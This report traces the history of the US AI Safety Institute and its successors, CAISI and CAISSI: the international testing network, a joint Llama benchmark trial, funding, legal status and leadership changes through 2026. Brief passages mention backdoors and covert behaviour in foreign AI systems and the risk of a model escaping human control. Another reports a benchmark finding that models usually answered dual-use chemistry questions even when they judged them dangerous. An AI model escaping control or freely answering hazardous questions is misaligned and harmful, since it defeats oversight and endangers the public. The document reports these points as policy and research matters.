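Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings used for fraud. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years, but the contributions add up to about $11.3 million only if one year of that money is counted. The largest contribution for a single year, $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, was for AI research and training in its partner countries, including work on synthetic content. The Knight Foundation gave $3 million, and Australia, the AI Safety Fund and the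 Omidyar Network provided the rest.

China was not a member of the network. TIME called its absence notable. It also reported that on the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a reasoning model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1. American officials presented the network partly as a way to keep the lead in setting standards. Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, told the meeting in a recorded speech that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". Raimondo had said in May that societies that uphold human rights should write the rules.

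Leaving China out probably made agreement easier, especially on national security tests. But it also left the network's methods without backing from the government of a country with some of the most capable developers. Members could still test a Chinese model if its developer published the weights, as they did with an American model in their first joint exercise.

### The Llama trial

The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They wanted to find out how well they could run the same tests together, and were not particularly interested in whether the model was safe. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that they therefore accepted benchmarks on which models already scored so highly that the results could reveal little new. They used GSM8K, which consists of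 school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model makes something up; and MMMLU, which tests general knowledge in fourteen languages.

The teams met weekly, recorded their choices and used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Their scores on the first two benchmarks were as follows.

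| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to limits on the length of its reasoning and to the way their software extracted its final answers. Either problem can make a model look worse at mathematics than it is. Singapore's corrected score almost matched the American one. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American, perhaps partly because the UK team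 used different examples.

The SQuAD2.0 scores, which measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, differed for another reason. The US team had spent extra time improving its instructions to the model, and got a score 9.4 points higher than the UK team's. Neither team had made a mistake. Putting effort into the instructions helps testers find out what a skilled user could get out of a model, while simple instructions are probably better for testing ordinary use. But if two governments report scores without explaining this choice, readers may think the governments disagree about the model.

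Only the US institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less available text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given all its worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap. The members suggested working with native speakers and writing examples in each language. Kenya, where Swahili is an official language, could have been especially useful for this.

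The members also discussed registering a test's design in advance and reporting a range of scores from different set-ups. Both are sensible remedies, and the trial's results support them. Three expert teams differed by several points when running a simple test on a public model, so a government should be careful about adopting a safety limit based on another country's score.

### The network under its new name

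In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the British technology department (DSIT, 2025). The ten members stayed the same. The United States remained active, and CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego that month on best practices for automated tests, according to NIST. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled.

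Its first full guidance document followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as building on existing publications, most notably NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests. American methods therefore still had considerable influence after the US gave up the leading role.

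*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent evaluators who use existing automated tests. It addresses the problem that the Llama trial had exposed on SQuAD2.0. It recommends that evaluators comparing models always score the answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If they improve their prompts between runs, they should record each change and its effect.

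The members left several harder subjects for later, including tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The US and UK institutes had already tested agents and safeguards in 2024, so the agreed methods covered only part of what governments were doing. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

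## Money, legal footing and the change of 2025

The institute did its testing, guidance and international work on a small budget. For each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute or its successor. (The US government's fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.)

### Ten million dollars a year

Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell, two from each party, asked for this extra $10 million in January 2024. They expected NIST to spend it on more staff, testing environments, research partnerships and work with companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*. The fiscal year was already three months old, and Congress had not yet passed a full budget for it.

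Congress agreed to up to $10 million for the institute but did not add it to NIST's budget. The money was to come from NIST's research funding, which Congress cut from $890 million to $857 million, according to Szakal (2024) in *NIST Budget Update*. If NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, it had about $43 million less for other research than the year before, a cut of almost 5%. Congress also sent $223 million through the same account to outside community projects, more than 20 times the institute's maximum.

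Congress cut NIST's total budget by over 10% that year, a figure the institute's supporters often cited. That total includes money that NIST only passes on to community projects. Without it, the cut was about 6%.

For 2025 the Biden administration asked for much more. NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary lists a requested increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Part of the increase was for the institute, and the rest was for NIST's wider work under Biden's executive order, such as helping organisations to measure AI risks. The summary does not give the institute's share. People sometimes describe the whole request as about $50 million for the institute, which is a little misleading.

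More than 80 organisations wrote to Congress in April 2024 to support the increase, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). They included the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, but also OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. AI developers were lobbying for a larger budget for an office that wanted to test their models, which fits Reich's view that voluntary testing served their interests.

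According to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, Senate appropriators backed NIST's full request, while the House version gave NIST $83.5 million less. Congress never settled the difference and passed a stopgap law instead. According to a letter to appropriators from Public Knowledge (2025) and other groups, the law took effect on 15 March 2025 and extended the 2024 arrangement until 30 September. The institute could still receive up to $10 million, but NIST did not get its increase.

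President Trump's outline budget for 2026, published in May 2025, had a single line for NIST and did not mention its AI work. Congress again provided up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In November 2026 the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a UK budget of about $80 million a year, though the UK has a much smaller AI industry.

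### The strain on NIST

In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee that the 2024 cuts had led the agency to freeze hiring, reduce its number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and pare back some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Some of those students and researchers had been working on standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological work, Axios reported. Locascio expected NIST to meet all its deadlines under the executive order, but warned that "it will be very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute.

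The institute had announced five new leaders the month before, so the freeze had evidently not stopped all hiring. This may explain why Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that new duties would distract it from its core programmes. His concern was reasonable, since NIST had to take the institute's money from its other research. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, was more worried about the buildings, which she said were putting some staff in real danger.

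The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine estimated that about 63% of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition. The Academies said the poor conditions had delayed work on technology and national security and seriously damaged specialised equipment. By 2023 NIST had put off more than $1 billion of maintenance. Congress then cut its maintenance funding from $130 million to $88 million for 2024, and NIST needed $55 million of that for recurring annual costs, which left $33 million for the backlog. At that rate, clearing it would take about 30 years, even if nothing else broke. The AI Safety Institute's funding request for 2025 therefore had to compete with urgent repairs.

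### An office without a law

A commerce secretary had set up the institute, so a later secretary could rename it, change its mission or close it without asking Congress. The budget laws gave it little protection, because permission to spend "up to" $10 million also allowed NIST to spend almost nothing.

To be secure, the institute needed an authorising law, which establishes an office and sets out its duties. Only Congress can repeal such a law, so a new administration cannot revoke it as it can an executive order. Congress would still have had to provide money through separate appropriations laws, so a hostile majority could have defunded the institute without abolishing it.

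In April 2024, Cantwell and Young introduced a bill for this purpose, the Future of AI Innovation Act, with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat. The Senate commerce committee approved it in July, and the House Science Committee approved a similar bill in September. Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both lapsed.

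Bipartisan support in committee was evidently not enough. Some members had reservations. Lucas feared overburdening NIST, and members of both parties had earlier complained about the institute's plans for research grants. The lack of urgency probably mattered too. The institute was already operating and had its $10 million, so congressional leaders could put off a vote without immediate consequence.

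### The change of administration

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. NIST no longer had to carry out the order's tasks, and the Commerce Department lost its main stated justification for the institute. The institute remained in place, and Congress still allowed NIST to spend money on it.

Kelly left about two weeks later, after a year as director. *US AI Safety Institute director leaves* (2025) reported that she would leave by the end of the week, as world leaders and technology executives headed to Paris for the next AI summit. Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* linked uncertainty about the institute's future to the revocation, but Kelly did not publicly give that as her reason for leaving.

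In February 2025 news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss employees who were still on probation. According to Fortune, that group included most of the institute's staff, so the plan could have nearly emptied the office. It is less clear what NIST actually did, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a count of the people the institute lost.

The institute appears to have kept enough staff to continue its work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes "significant changes" at the start of Trump's term but also reports that the office continued to test models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

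### The conversion into CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He said CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

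Lutnick's accusation does not fit the institute well, since its guidance was voluntary and its published tests mostly concerned hacking, biology and software. He also kept national security as the main reason for testing. The accusation fits Biden's overall AI policy better, since that policy included compulsory reporting to another part of the Commerce Department.

The two missions differed as follows.

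| Subject | The institute | CAISI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Frontier models, before and after release | Commercial AI systems, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Capabilities of adversaries' systems, backdoors in them, foreign influence, and the state of international competition |
| Guidance | Safety practices, including protection against misuse | Security practices and help for industry with voluntary standards |
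| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Other governments | A common understanding of risks and compatible practices | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and US dominance of AI standards |

CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute's funding, welcomed this in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) emphasized the change more, describing a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI.

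MacKenzie is right about the testing, since hacking, biology and chemistry were already among the institute's main subjects and CAISI could continue that work with the same methods. But the word "demonstrable" could discourage research on risks that nobody has yet shown to exist, such as a model escaping human control. Lutnick did not include that danger among his examples, though Biden's order had listed it. He did ask CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

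The international role changed most. The institute had started a network to help governments agree on methods, while CAISI had to defend American companies against foreign rules. These jobs can overlap, but they conflict when another government wants to make a shared test a legal requirement.

By March 2026 CAISI had moved further towards promoting American AI. A NIST presentation (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas as the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The list did not include testing models for dangerous abilities, though such testing could support several of the five aims.

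### When Christiano left

Christiano, the most prominent of the institute's technical staff, stayed through the conversion. On 4 August 2026 he announced that he was returning to the Alignment Research Center as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would still spend some of his time advising governments and AI developers.

He therefore gave up full-time government work by August 2026 but did not leave CAISI completely. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September, the foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. He would take no part in CAISI's work on matters related to OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest but also excludes him from the work Raimondo hired him to lead.

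### The agreements that survived

CAISI kept and expanded the institute's access to unreleased models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI had renegotiated these to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI action plan.

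The number of developers with announced testing agreements had grown from two to five. The department announced the new agreements a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering more oversight of AI models, possibly including government clearance before release. The prospect of stricter oversight may have made voluntary testing more attractive, as California's bill may have done in 2024.

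A research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, also survived. The two sides announced it in February 2025, during the institute's most uncertain weeks. In October 2026 they published their first benchmark under it, DualChem, on a subject the government had chosen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

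Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

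### The centre in late 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in April before the White House forced him out over his ties to the company, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure, although PYMNTS also cited a report that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

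In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). The office then changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, opens with Lutnick's 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI".

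In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre still had $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed in its tests, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It still published guidance on testing, and NIST invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps people do things they could not do without it.

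The centre still lacked the legal protection that supporters had sought in 2024. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. He was also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft that would combine the centre's authorisation with provisions overriding many state AI laws. This could make the centre's future depend on a much more divisive question.

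Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the centre keeps its test results private, because outsiders cannot check whether anyone has altered them.
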